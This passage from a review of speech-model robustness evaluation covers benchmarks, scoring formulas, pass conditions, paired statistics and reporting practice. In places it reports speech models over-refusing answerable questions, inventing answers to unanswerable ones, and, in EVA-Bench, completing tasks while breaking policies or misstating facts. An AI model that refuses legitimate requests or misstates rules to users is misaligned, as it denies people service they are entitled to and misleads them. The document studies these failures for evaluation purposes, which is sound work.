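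| Model | Version | Answered silence | Answered at −20 dB | Refused clean audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Unmodified | 73.3% | 59.4% | 3.0% |
| | Written instruction | 47.8% | 38.9% | 15.5% |
| | Trained vectors | 0.0% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | Unmodified | 39.1% | 27.7% | 7.2% |
| | Written instruction | 40.2% | 28.1% | 7.5% |
| | Trained vectors | 0.0% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Unmodified | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
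| | Written instruction | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| | Trained vectors | 6.7% | 13.4% | 0.0% |

As on MMAR, the instruction made Qwen2.5-Omni refuse more clean questions (here five times as many), although it also reduced guessing. It did almost nothing for the other two models. Oddly, on all three benchmarks, both unmodified Qwen models answered more often when the recording was silent than when it was full of noise, although silence contains no information.

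The trained vectors did much better on all three measures, but the training included both of these conditions, with refusal as the target. *AnchorPrompt* therefore describes the results as adherence to trained targets rather than detection of missing evidence. The training targets also depended on the condition, not the item. When 80% of a recording was silenced, the target was still the model's answer to the clean recording, even if the deciding word was in the silenced part. A model trained this way may learn to decline on total silence and guess on almost everything else. At −20 dB, it may decline questions that are still answerable.

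### A conclusion that depended on synthetic speech

A cascade seems well placed to notice missing information because its language model can check a written transcript. Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* by comparing Qwen2-Audio with a cascade of Whisper and the language model Qwen2.5-7B. They used recordings of read passages with no added noise, and the unanswerable questions were about things the passage didn't establish.

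The paper's first test set had 100 questions about passages read by a synthetic voice. A language model generated the unanswerable questions, and people checked them. The paper's summary reports that Qwen2-Audio invented answers to 92.5% of the unanswerable questions and the cascade to 2.5%, but these figures come from different prompts. One prompt only asked for an answer, while the other allowed the model to say that the audio didn't provide the information.

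The second test set had 376 questions about passages read by 40 people. Crowdworkers wrote its unanswerable questions to look answerable. The table shows both sets.

| System and prompt | Synthetic: invented answers | Synthetic: over-refusal | Human: invented answers | Human: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, plain | 92.5% | 6.7% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio, may decline | 17.5% | 61.7% | 69.8% | 0.7% |
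| Cascade, plain | 62.5% | 0.0% | 87.2% | 0.7% |
| Cascade, may decline | 2.5% | 6.7% | 67.7% | 11.3% |

When both systems received the same prompt, the cascade was ahead on synthetic speech by 30 points with the plain prompt and 15 points with the prompt that allowed declining. On human speech with permission to decline, its hallucination rate was about the same as Qwen2-Audio's, but it refused far more answerable questions. If 50 of 1,000 requests were unanswerable, Qwen2-Audio would, at these rates, invent 35 answers and refuse 7 answerable requests, while the cascade would invent 34 and refuse 107.

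The two sets differ in both the voices and the questions, so comparing them can't show which caused the change. A paired subset isolates the effect of the voice. It has 214 questions, 126 of them unanswerable, about passages for which Nesterenko and colleagues had both a synthetic and a human recording. When the systems were allowed to decline, the cascade's hallucination rate rose from 11.1% on the synthetic voice to 65.9% on the human one. Qwen2-Audio's fell from 78.6% to 72.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

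The cascade's language model sees only the transcript, and nothing else changed, so the transcripts must be responsible. Whisper turned "Monterey" into "Ontario" and "Khanbaliq" into "Can Balik" on the human recordings. It's less clear why errors like these would make a language model answer more unanswerable questions, since one might expect it to decline more often when the transcript is garbled. Running the language model on correct transcripts of the human recordings would test whether transcription errors are the cause.

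Qwen2-Audio's hallucination rate depended much more on the questions than on the voice. On synthetic speech, the rate was 17.5% with the generated questions and 78.6% with those written to look answerable. This comparison is less controlled, because the passages and their length changed too. Both systems use Qwen language models, and one speech synthesiser produced all the synthetic recordings, so these effects may differ in size on other systems.

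Running a model repeatedly is a poor way to catch invented answers. When Nesterenko and colleagues sampled ten responses per question, Qwen2-Audio either answered all ten times or declined all ten times on 92% of the unanswerable questions. A measure of disagreement between the samples predicted invented answers no better than chance.

### Whether asking again helps

A request to repeat is only useful if the model understands the reply. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) describes a system that asks about the specific part it missed, for example "What did you say before 'so we'?" This question is easier to answer than "Sorry?", but in some of the paper's examples the recogniser also misheard the repetition, and the corrected transcript was no better.

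*Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) measured how much such misrecognition reduces the benefit of clarification. On one noisy test set, clarification reduced word error rate by about 30% when a simulated user spoke the replies, and by over 45% when the system received them as text. It also counted the cases in which clarification made the transcript worse. In a single-turn test such as *Pardon?*, a model gets credit for asking for clarification. To check whether the user then gets an answer, the evaluator has to play a reply under the same noise and score the next response.

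### When the voice contradicts the words

A speaker can say cheerful words in a sad voice, and a model that uses only the words will miss the sadness. *DEAF* (2026) tests this with over 2,700 synthetic recordings, some with sound that matches the words and some with sound that conflicts with them. In the mismatched recordings, a happy sentence is spoken in a sad voice, a sentence about a kitchen is heard over traffic noise, or a sentence about being a grandmother is spoken in a young man's voice. The model has to describe the sound, for instance by naming the emotion in the voice.

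The benchmark has three levels. At level 1, only the spoken words are misleading. At level 2, the spoken words are neutral, but a written prompt describes the sound wrongly. At level 3, the spoken words and the prompt are both misleading. An LLM judge labels each response "correct" if it fits the sound, "trap" if it fits the misleading text, and "other" if it fits neither. The table shows accuracy on mismatched recordings for five of the seven models.

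| Model | Emotion, level 1 | Emotion, level 3 | Background, level 1 | Background, level 3 | Speaker, level 1 | Speaker, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.1% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 54.7% | 34.1% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 14.6% | 3.4% | 7.9% | 2.3% | 66.4% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 6.0% | 0.1% | 14.3% | 7.9% | 71.1% | 32.8% |
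| SALMONN | 9.8% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 1.7% | 72.8% | 27.6% |

*DEAF* concludes that text dominates, and these scores mostly support that. Models could often tell a speaker's age or gender when the words suggested otherwise, but seldom the emotion or the background. GPT-4o-Audio's near-zero scores for speakers may be due to refusals, which count as "other", since GPT-4o declined to identify speakers from their voices in the chat-audio attacks test. Some of the synthetic emotions and quieter backgrounds may be hard for people to recognise too, but *DEAF* has no human baseline to check this. A level with neutral words and no misleading prompt would measure how well the models recognise the sounds alone.

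The paper's main metric is the Acoustic Robustness Score:

$$\mathrm{ARS} = \frac{2\cdot\mathrm{Acc}\cdot\mathrm{ASS}}{\mathrm{Acc}+\mathrm{ASS}}$$

Acc is accuracy on mismatched recordings. The Acoustic Sensitivity Score (ASS) is the share of pairs in which the judge labels the matched and mismatched versions differently.

This definition has a serious flaw because it compares the judge's labels instead of the model's answers. A perfect model is labeled "correct" on both versions, so its sensitivity and robustness score are both 0. A model that uses only the words is labeled "correct" on every matched recording and "trap" on every mismatched one, so its sensitivity is 100%. The results for speaker identity at level 1 show this effect.

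| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 72.8% | 27.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 71.1% | 28.9% | 41.1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 66.4% | 33.6% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.7% | 41.4% | 47.1% |

The robustness score ranks these four models in the reverse order of their accuracy. For the first three, accuracy and sensitivity add up to 100%, as they do when a model gets every matched recording right. In that case, the robustness score can't exceed 50%.

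The flaw also undermines *DEAF*'s explanation that models detect the sound but rely on the text. *DEAF* infers this from high sensitivity with low accuracy, but a model that used only the words would produce the same pattern. Accuracy on mismatched recordings, reported with the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right, is a better measure.

A model can describe a sound correctly without using that information in conversation, so evaluators who care about its replies need to score them directly. *BoSS* (2025) found that models rarely adapted their language to a speaker's age even when they had inferred it. When Miller and colleagues tested audio models as judges, they found a similar gap between naming an emotion and choosing a fitting reply.

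### Should a model treat all voices alike?

One view is that ignoring the speaker's voice is a weakness, because it conveys part of the meaning. *ParaS2S* (2025) gives its top score to replies that comfort a sad user, respond to sarcasm, use slang with a young user or suggest different swimwear depending on the user's gender. On this view, Yang and colleagues' comparison with the clean response could penalise a model for responding to the opposite emotion in the voice.

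The objection to these tests is that people with different voices should get the same service. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) point out that some benchmarks reward behaviour that others penalise as stereotyping. Their own evaluation counts adaptation to age or gender as correct only if the user asks for it. Of the eight models they tested, most personalised poorly when they had to infer age or gender from the voice. Stating the speaker's age or gender in writing improved personalisation but also increased stereotyping. Much of the stereotyping persisted when the models received only a transcript, so it probably comes from the language model rather than the voice.

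A similarity score can't show whether the response to a request should change. *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models* (Choi, Seol et al., 2025) used four male and four female synthetic voices to ask the same multiple-choice questions, and measured how much the models' choices overlapped between the two groups. If the male voices get A three times and B once, and the female voices get A twice and B twice, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. For six versions of LLaMA-Omni, the overlap was 0.91 to 0.95 on questions where equal treatment is the goal, such as which restaurant to choose. It was almost as high, at 0.83 to 0.94, on questions where Choi and colleagues expected the answer to depend on gender.

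Some of those expectations are debatable. One of Choi and colleagues' examples is "What are my sex chromosomes?", but a voice is weak evidence for the answer, a concern they raise themselves. When they allowed a neutral option, the models tended to choose it on these questions too, which may well be the most sensible response.

The two positions conflict less if the evaluator separates what a speaker is expressing from who the speaker is. Anger or sarcasm is often part of the message, so it's reasonable to expect a model to respond to it. An accent or a deep voice usually isn't, and shouldn't change the answer to a factual question. Safety is the hardest case. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) gives a response +1 for advising a child to seek an adult's help, 0 for general advice, and −1 for sending an adult to a guardian. This rewards apt advice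 and penalises mistakes, but the share of responses with each score is more useful than the average, because an average of 0 could mean that every response was general or that half were apt and half were wrong.

### Labelling each item before the run

Whether a response should change depends partly on the recording and partly on how the product is meant to behave. Evaluators who decide on the intended behavior after seeing the responses can excuse almost any failure. The table shows possible labels for a general-purpose assistant.

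| Request and altered audio | Expected outcome | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Longest river in South America, with light traffic | Same answer | Another river, or a refusal |
| The same request, with "South" inaudible | Ask which continent | Any river |
| The same request, in another accent | Same answer | Different facts, or a less helpful reply |
| "You really thought of everything", said angrily | Acknowledge the complaint | Cheerful thanks |
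| "Should I worry about that noise?", with a smoke alarm in place of birdsong | Warn about a possible fire | The reply suited to birdsong |
| "How many of these tablets can I take?", in a child's voice | As the written policy requires | Advice that breaks the policy |

The following procedure produces such labels.

1. **Mark what the answer depends on.** For each request, write down the words or sounds without which the answer would be a guess. An automatic rule can miss some of them. Huang and colleagues chose function words to cover from classes that include particles, and standard tagging software puts "not" in that class.
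2. **Write the policy on voices.** State whether the reply may depend on tone, age, gender, accent and background sound, and for which requests. Product and safety staff should agree to it, because it isn't a technical question.
3. **Have people listen to the altered recording.** Three listeners who haven't seen the transcript or heard the clean version write down what they heard and what the answer is. People who already know the words tend to hear them in the noise. If all three get the deciding words, the item is answerable, and if none does, it is unanswerable. For a split, accept either the right answer or a request to repeat, and report these items separately. Label individual recordings, not whole noise levels.
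4. **Assign one expected outcome.** The choices are the same answer, the same facts in a different manner, a different answer, a request to repeat, or a statement that the recording doesn't contain the information. The last two differ, because asking the user to repeat is pointless if the user never gave the information.
5. **Write an acceptable and an unacceptable response.** The judge needs both, along with a rule for partial credit and for responses that hedge.
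6. **Have a second person label the items independently.** In *HalluAudio*, agreement between annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, and the researchers revised or dropped 4–5% of the items. Nesterenko and colleagues' annotators agreed on 16 of 20 shared items, and the researchers dropped the other four.
7. **Balance the set.** For every unanswerable item, include an answerable one with the same kind and amount of alteration. Otherwise a model can score well by refusing whenever it hears noise. Include unanswerable questions that look answerable, and some human recordings, since correct labels on easy synthetic items can still lead to a wrong conclusion.
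8. **Freeze the labels, then run the model.** If a label turns out to be wrong, correct it for every model and condition, keep a record of the change, and rescore everything.

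## Combining the measures into one verdict

Each response has several scores, such as correctness, fluency, timing and similarity to the response to clean audio. To choose a model or approve a release, the evaluator must combine these scores into a verdict. They can report them side by side as a profile, average them with weights, or set conditions that every response must pass. These methods can favour different systems.

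### An average that picks the less accurate system

Suppose two systems get these scores under noise:

| System | Correctness | Fluency | Similarity to the clean response | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

X has the higher average score, although Y is correct more often. If fluency and similarity share the remaining weight equally, Y scores higher overall only when correctness gets more than about 49% of the total weight. The evaluator has to judge whether correctness deserves that much, since this can't be calculated. It probably does for advice about medicines, but perhaps not for a bedtime story. Similarity is a questionable measure to include, since a model can also score well on it by repeating its mistakes.

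Suppose the correctness and fluency scores are the shares of responses that are correct and fluent, and that a response must be both to pass. X can't pass more than 60% of the time, because only 60% of its responses are correct. Y must pass at least 60% of the time, even if none of its wrong responses are also disfluent, so it passes at least as often as X. With similarity as a third condition, X would pass between 48% and 60% of the time and Y between 30% and 70%. The evaluator can't tell from the averages which passes more often, and has to count the responses that meet all three conditions.

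| Method | Works well for | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Profile of separate scores | Finding out which ability got worse | Whether the same responses failed on several measures |
| Weighted average | Ranking systems when a gain on one measure really can make up for a loss on another | A serious failure on one measure, and the influence of the weights |
| Pass conditions | Requirements that nothing else can make up for | How narrowly a response failed, and further damage once most responses already fail |

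Applying the conditions in sequence also shows where responses fail. If 190 of 200 noisy requests get a reply in time, 150 of those replies have the expected outcome, and the model pronounces the key details correctly in 141 of those, the pass rate is 70.5%. Most of the failures occur at the second step. A different order would move some failures from one step to another, since a reply can be both late and wrong, but the pass rate would stay the same.

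### Pass conditions in EVA-Bench

*EVA-Bench* uses pass conditions because an average can hide a major failure on one metric. A conversation passes on accuracy if the final database is exactly right and the agent scores at least 0.5 for faithfulness (keeping to its policies and what its tools returned) and at least 0.95 for saying names, codes and amounts correctly. It passes on experience if the agent scores at least 0.8 for turn-taking and at least 0.5 each for conciseness and for moving the conversation forward.

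The table shows the experience scores of two cascades on clean audio. The average is calculated from the published scores.

| Recogniser, language model and synthesiser | Turn-taking | Conciseness | Progress | Average | Conversations passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-3, GPT-5.4, Sonic 3 | 0.283 | 0.835 | 0.737 | 0.62 | 0.7% |
| Whisper, Qwen3.5-27B, Voxtral | 0.561 | 0.685 | 0.612 | 0.62 | 27.3% |

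The averages are the same, but the second cascade passed about 40 times as often. The first was slow, with an average delay of over five seconds on turns that involved a tool call, but it passed 50.4% of conversations on accuracy, compared with 20.5% for the second. A buyer has to choose between speed and accuracy, and a single combined score would hide that choice.

Strict pass conditions can also hide the effect of noise. The seven cascades passed so few conversations on experience, even with clean audio, that their pass rates had little room to fall when *EVA-Bench* added coffee-shop noise. Their turn-taking scores still dropped by 0.12 on average. Evaluators who use pass conditions should therefore also publish the underlying scores.

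*EVA-Bench* ran each clean scenario five times and reports three summaries. Pass@1 is the share of all conversations that pass, and pass@k is the share of scenarios with at least one pass in $k$ attempts. Pass^k, the reliability measure that *DuplexWorld* also reports, is calculated as

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{p}_i^{\,k}$$

Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the pass rate on scenario $i$. With $k=5$, a scenario that the system passes four times out of five contributes $0.8^5 = 0.33$. On accuracy, the cascade with GPT-5.4 scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 on pass@1 (50.4% against 46.7%) and pass@k (80.9% against 71.0%), but lower on pass^k (21.7% against 28.3%). The confidence intervals overlap on pass@1 and pass^k, so it isn't certain which system is more reliable.

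### Separate scores under interfering speech

Zhong and colleagues gave no overall score for their three versions of a spoken dialogue model. They reported BLEU, embedding similarity, response latency and the share of requests answered within 1.5 seconds. In the multi-turn test, they also measured how often the model stopped talking when the user interrupted.

This profile shows that the component for suppressing other voices improved timely replies much more than successful stops. With other people talking in the background, it raised the share of timely replies by 21.8 percentage points compared with training on noisy data alone. Successful stops rose only from 99.0% to 99.8% because they were already close to 100%. When background noise was added to the interfering voices, the component's advantage in timely replies fell to 13.2 points.

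The scores in a profile can overlap, however. Zhong and colleagues counted every late or missing reply as 1.5 seconds when they averaged latency. If $L$ is the reported latency and $a$ is the share answered in time, the average latency of the timely replies must be

$$t = \frac{L - 1.5\,(1-a)}{a}$$

| Version of the model | Reported latency | Answered in time | Latency of timely replies |
|---|---|---|---|
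| Trained on clean speech | 1.39 s | 13.9% | about 0.7 s |
| Trained with noisy data | 0.97 s | 69.2% | about 0.7 s |
| With added suppression of other voices | 0.82 s | 91.0% | about 0.75 s |

Zhong and colleagues describe the last version's responses as faster. But the replies that arrived in time took about as long in every version, so the lower average comes from fewer late or missing replies. A composite score that included both average latency and the share answered in time would count the same improvement twice.

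Replies that count as failures on latency can also raise the text scores. The version trained on clean speech had an average embedding similarity of 0.22, but its timely replies would have contributed only 0.14 even if they had all matched the reference perfectly. The rest must come from late replies or from the similarity that even unrelated texts have. Counting the replies that were both timely and correct would avoid this problem.

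### Sample counts as weights

In *TELEVAL*, Li and colleagues supplement string matching and LLM grades with three measures of the spoken reply: its sound quality, its agreement with the model's written answer, and the emotion in the voice. They combine everything into one score, weighting each part by its number of samples.

This gives every test item the same influence, but some kinds of items are much easier to produce than others. One clean recording can yield a noisy version for every type and level of noise. *TELEVAL* lists 40,340 samples for correct content and 2,240 for appropriate conversation. Of the content samples, 19,500 test noise and other acoustic damage. If the audio measures are left out, a 10-point gain on every conversation task would raise the score by about half a point, as would a gain of just over one point on the acoustic samples.

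The weights can reverse a ranking. The next table is a rough calculation from the published averages for the twelve text tasks.

| Weighting | Mimo-Audio-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| By number of samples | 44.6 | 36.2 |
| Every task counts equally | 36.9 | 42.8 |

Mimo-Audio-Instruct wins when the measures are weighted by sample count, because it had the best robustness score of the twelve models, 56.97%. If the measures are weighted equally, Qwen2.5-Omni wins because its replies were more conversational. The full score also includes the audio measures, on which Mimo did badly, so the gap between the two models in the official score may be smaller or even reversed. Mimo's robustness score is also based on its written answers, which often differed from what it said aloud.

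### A ranking whose ingredients changed

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, launched its Speech to Speech Index in June 2026 as a plain average of three scores, for spoken reasoning, conversational dynamics (pauses, turns and interruptions) and customer-service tasks from *τ-Voice*. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 came first with 77.2%, ahead of xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 with 75.7%.

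Grok had the best score on two of the three components. It completed 52.1% of the customer-service tasks, compared with 39.8% for GPT-Realtime-2. But the averages imply that Grok scored only about 78% on conversational dynamics and GPT-Realtime-2 about 95%, which put GPT-Realtime-2 first overall. A company that needs an agent to finish tasks might reasonably have chosen Grok, the runner-up.

In August, Artificial Analysis added a score for human preference, then replaced conversational dynamics with the rate at which models completed tasks for human callers. The four components of version 2.0 each count for 25%, according to its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. Scores from June and from version 2.0 aren't comparable because the index no longer includes conversational dynamics, the component that had put GPT-Realtime-2 ahead.

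Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, because influence also depends on how far apart the scores are. The preference component starts from an Elo rating, a scale computed from people's votes between pairs of models, and converts it into the expected share of wins against a model rated 800:

$$\text{Arena Score} = \frac{100}{1+10^{(800-\text{Elo})/400}}$$

A rating of 1000 gives a score of 76.0 and a rating of 1100 gives 84.9, a difference of 8.9 points. If the formula used 1000 as its baseline rating, the same two models would score 50.0 and 64.0, a difference of 14 points. The choice of baseline therefore affects how much human preference counts, even though its official weight stays at 25%.

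The way a test handles missing answers also affects the score. Until March 2026, the reasoning test left out questions that a model didn't answer. A model that answered 900 of 1,000 questions and got 810 right would score 90% under that rule and 81% under the current one. In a noise test, leaving out missing answers could make a model look better even as noise causes it to answer fewer questions.

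The index doesn't compare clean and altered versions of the same recording, so it can't show how much noise lowers a model's score. A separate test by Artificial Analysis, *τ-Entity*, comes closer by running each of its 200 tasks with regular audio, heavy channel noise and heavy speech effects. In each task, the agent must collect one exact value over the phone, such as an email address. A task counts as a success only if the value is right in all three conditions. This is a demanding measure of reliability, but separate results for each condition are needed to show what caused the failures.

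### Benchmarks and user preferences

A composite of benchmark scores may not predict what users like. In *Mind the Gap*, Li, Held and colleagues (2025) had 484 paid participants speak requests to six systems and vote on pairs of written answers. They compared the 7,500 votes with the systems' results on twenty speech benchmarks covering emotion, sarcasm, accent, transcription, questions about speech and other tasks.

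No benchmark had a Kendall correlation above 0.33 with the users' preferences. With six systems and no ties, a correlation of 0.33 means that a benchmark ordered 10 of the 15 pairs as the users did. A random ranking does at least that well nearly a quarter of the time.

The researchers then removed redundant benchmarks and used the rest together to predict the votes. Differences in benchmark scores explained about 30% of the variance. Adding which systems were being compared to the statistical model raised this to 99%, which suggests that users had fairly stable preferences that the benchmarks mostly did not measure. GPT-4o came first on more of the benchmark tasks than any other model, but users preferred a cascade of Whisper and Llama 3. In a sample of 100 explanations, 31% mentioned the level of detail and 11% mentioned accuracy.

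Only two benchmarks had a significant positive association with the votes. One tested answers to questions about speech, so the association makes sense. The other tested whether models could guess a speaker's age, and every model did worse than random guessing. An evaluator who fitted weights to these votes would therefore reward meaningless scores on the age benchmark.

The study is limited to six systems, single requests, written answers and participants living in the United States, and it doesn't vary the noise. With so few systems, it can't rule out that some benchmarks predict preferences fairly well, and the 30% is uncertain. But it gives evaluators good reason not to present a composite as a measure of user satisfaction unless they have compared it with users' choices. Fitting the weights to preferences wouldn't solve the problem, since people may prefer a detailed wrong answer to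 a short correct one. It's safer to report preference and correctness separately.

### A scorecard for 200 paired requests

In a hypothetical test, two models answer the same 200 requests, once with clean audio and once with noise. Both models get the same ROUGE-L score when their responses to the noisy audio are compared with their responses to the clean audio.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
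| Mean ROUGE-L, noisy against clean | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Right on both | 152 | 120 |
| Right on clean, wrong in noise | 8 | 40 |
| Wrong on clean, right in noise | 6 | 10 |
| Wrong on both | 34 | 30 |
| Accuracy, clean | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy, noisy | 79% | 65% |
| Net loss | 2 (1 point) | 30 (15 points) |
| Total flips | 14 (7%) | 50 (25%) |
| Flips between two clean runs | 12 (6%) | 14 (7%) |
| McNemar's statistic | 0.29 | 18 |

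A has barely more flips under noise than between two clean runs, while B has more than three times as many. Their ROUGE-L scores are equal, so they do not show this difference.

McNemar's test asks whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other by more than chance would explain. Without the continuity correction, a small adjustment that some software applies, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

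where $b$ is the number of right-to-wrong flips and $c$ the number of wrong-to-right flips. A gets $(8-6)^2/14 = 0.29$ and B gets $(40-10)^2/50 = 18$. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, so there is strong evidence that noise lowered B's accuracy and no clear evidence that it lowered A's. When there are few flips, as with A, an exact binomial test is more reliable. Here it leads to the same conclusion, with a p-value of 0.79.

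The scorecard also needs total flips, because a model with 40 flips in each direction would get a statistic of 0.

### Paired bootstrap intervals

A significance test doesn't show how large the loss might be. For that, the evaluator can use a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw 200 requests at random from the original 200, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep each request's clean and noisy results together, and calculate the loss in accuracy.
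3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For A, the interval runs from about −2.5 to 4.5 points, so a small gain and a moderate loss are both plausible. For B, it runs from about 8.5 to 21.5 points. If the evaluator treated the clean and noisy results as separate samples, A's margin of error would grow from about 3.7 to 7.9 points, because the calculation would ignore that most requests had the same outcome in both conditions.

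A significant loss for model B and a non-significant one for model A don't prove that the models differ. To test whether they do, the evaluator repeatedly draws a sample of requests, uses the same sample for both models, and calculates the difference between their losses. If a request has several voices, noise clips or runs, the evaluator should draw all of its versions together, because they aren't independent. McNemar's test isn't valid if the evaluator counts each version as a new request.

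The bootstrap also works for graded scores and rankings. In *TELEVAL*, Li and colleagues resampled five models' responses on three conversation tasks 1,000 times. The top positions were stable, but some models with close scores had overlapping rank intervals.

*EVA-Bench* tested the effects of accents and noise with a paired sign-flip permutation test. The test repeatedly reverses the sign of a random selection of the scenarios' score changes and counts how often the resulting average is as large as the real one. *EVA-Bench* also corrected for the number of tests. Without a correction, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm when noise has no effect.

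### Results by noise level

Averaging over noise levels can hide a sudden collapse. In this invented example, both models have an average accuracy of 68%.

| Model | 20 dB | 10 dB | 0 dB | −5 dB | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80% | 78% | 74% | 40% | 68% | 40% |
| D | 72% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 68% | 63% |

C is the better choice for a quiet office and D for a workshop. If the evaluator knows how often users encounter each noise level, a mean weighted by those frequencies is more useful than an unweighted one. The report should still include the scores for each level because another product will have different users.

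The effects of different conditions can also add up. In *EVA-Bench*, the cascades' average task completion fell by 10 points with a French accent, 10 points with coffee-shop noise and 19 points with both. The direct models' average stayed within 5 points of its clean score, even with both. Averaging the three conditions would give the cascades a loss of 13 points, which understates the loss for a caller with an accent in a noisy café.

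Evaluators should interpret the worst score with some caution, because the lowest of many results partly reflects bad luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% in each of 11 conditions, and the evaluator tests 100 separate requests in each. The lowest of the 11 scores will be about 63% on average, even though no condition is harder than the others. Models tested in more conditions will also tend to have lower worst scores. To reduce this effect, evaluators can name the most important severe condition before the run, or test the worst one again with new requests. They also need to check the expected-outcome labels, because the expected outcome can differ at the highest noise level.

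### Choosing which responses to read

No evaluator can read every response, but disagreements between metrics point to the most informative ones.

| Disagreement | What it may reveal |
|---|---|
| High word overlap, but the answer flipped | A changed number, name or "not" |
| Low word overlap, but both answers are right | Harmless rewording, or a bad addition that the answer check ignored |
| The judge passes a response that the entailment check marks as a contradiction | A mistake by the judge or by the entailment model |
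| Right in the text stream, wrong in the transcribed speech | A recogniser error, or speech that differs from the text |
| Task completed, but low faithfulness | A false statement about a fee or rule |

The last pattern is common in *EVA-Bench*. GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed 73.9% of its tasks but had an average faithfulness score of only 0.36, so it must often have reached the right result while breaking a policy or misstating something.

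In *TELEVAL*, Li and colleagues also learned something from a disagreement between scores. Three models classified cues in a user's speech fairly well but responded poorly to the same cues in conversation. Li and colleagues read the responses and found that models sometimes described the cue instead of reacting to it. When a user sneezed, Kimi-Audio mentioned the sneeze but neither answered the question nor showed any concern. Reading the responses also helped explain the low scores. Of 20 low-scoring replies by Mimo-Audio-Instruct to emotional users, 15 failed because of their form, such as stiff templates. GPT-4o's main problem was that it missed the user's emotional state, which happened in 9 of 14 replies.

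Responses chosen this way aren't a fair sample, so the evaluator should also read some on which the metrics agree. Suppose the metrics disagree on 40 of 200 responses. The evaluator reads 30 of these and finds 12 judge errors, then reads 20 of the other 160 and finds one. The estimated number of errors is

$$40\times\frac{12}{30} + 160\times\frac{1}{20} = 16 + 8 = 24$$

or 12% of all responses. Simply dividing 13 errors by 50 responses would give 26%. The estimate of 8 is rough because it rests on a single error, so reading more of the 160 would help most. The readers shouldn't know which metric flagged a response, or which audio condition it came from.

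### Minimum reporting list

A report on a robustness test should state at least the following:

- **Requests:** how many there are, their languages, whether the voices are human or synthetic, and the expected outcome of each.
- **Audio:** every perturbation and its level, how the evaluator produced it, and whether people could still understand the recordings.
- **Runs:** the model version, dates, prompt, temperature and number of runs, with the repeat baseline.
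- **Outcomes in each condition:** right and wrong answers, refusals, requests to repeat, and missing or late replies. State how the scores treat missing replies, and how many runs the evaluator excluded or repeated.
- **Paired results:** the number of requests right both times, wrong both times and flipped in each direction, with the net loss, its 95% interval and the method used to calculate it.
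- **Noise levels:** the score at each level, the mean, and the worst condition.
- **Metrics:** software versions and settings, the judge model and its instructions, and its agreement with people in each condition.
- **Any composite:** the separate scores, the formula, the weights or thresholds, the reasons for choosing them, and whether the ranking changes under other reasonable choices. Fix the formula before the run.
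- **Human reading:** how many responses people read, how the evaluator selected them, and what kinds of errors they found.
- **Data:** the scores for every request and, where privacy allows, the responses and audio, so that others can recalculate the verdict with different weights.
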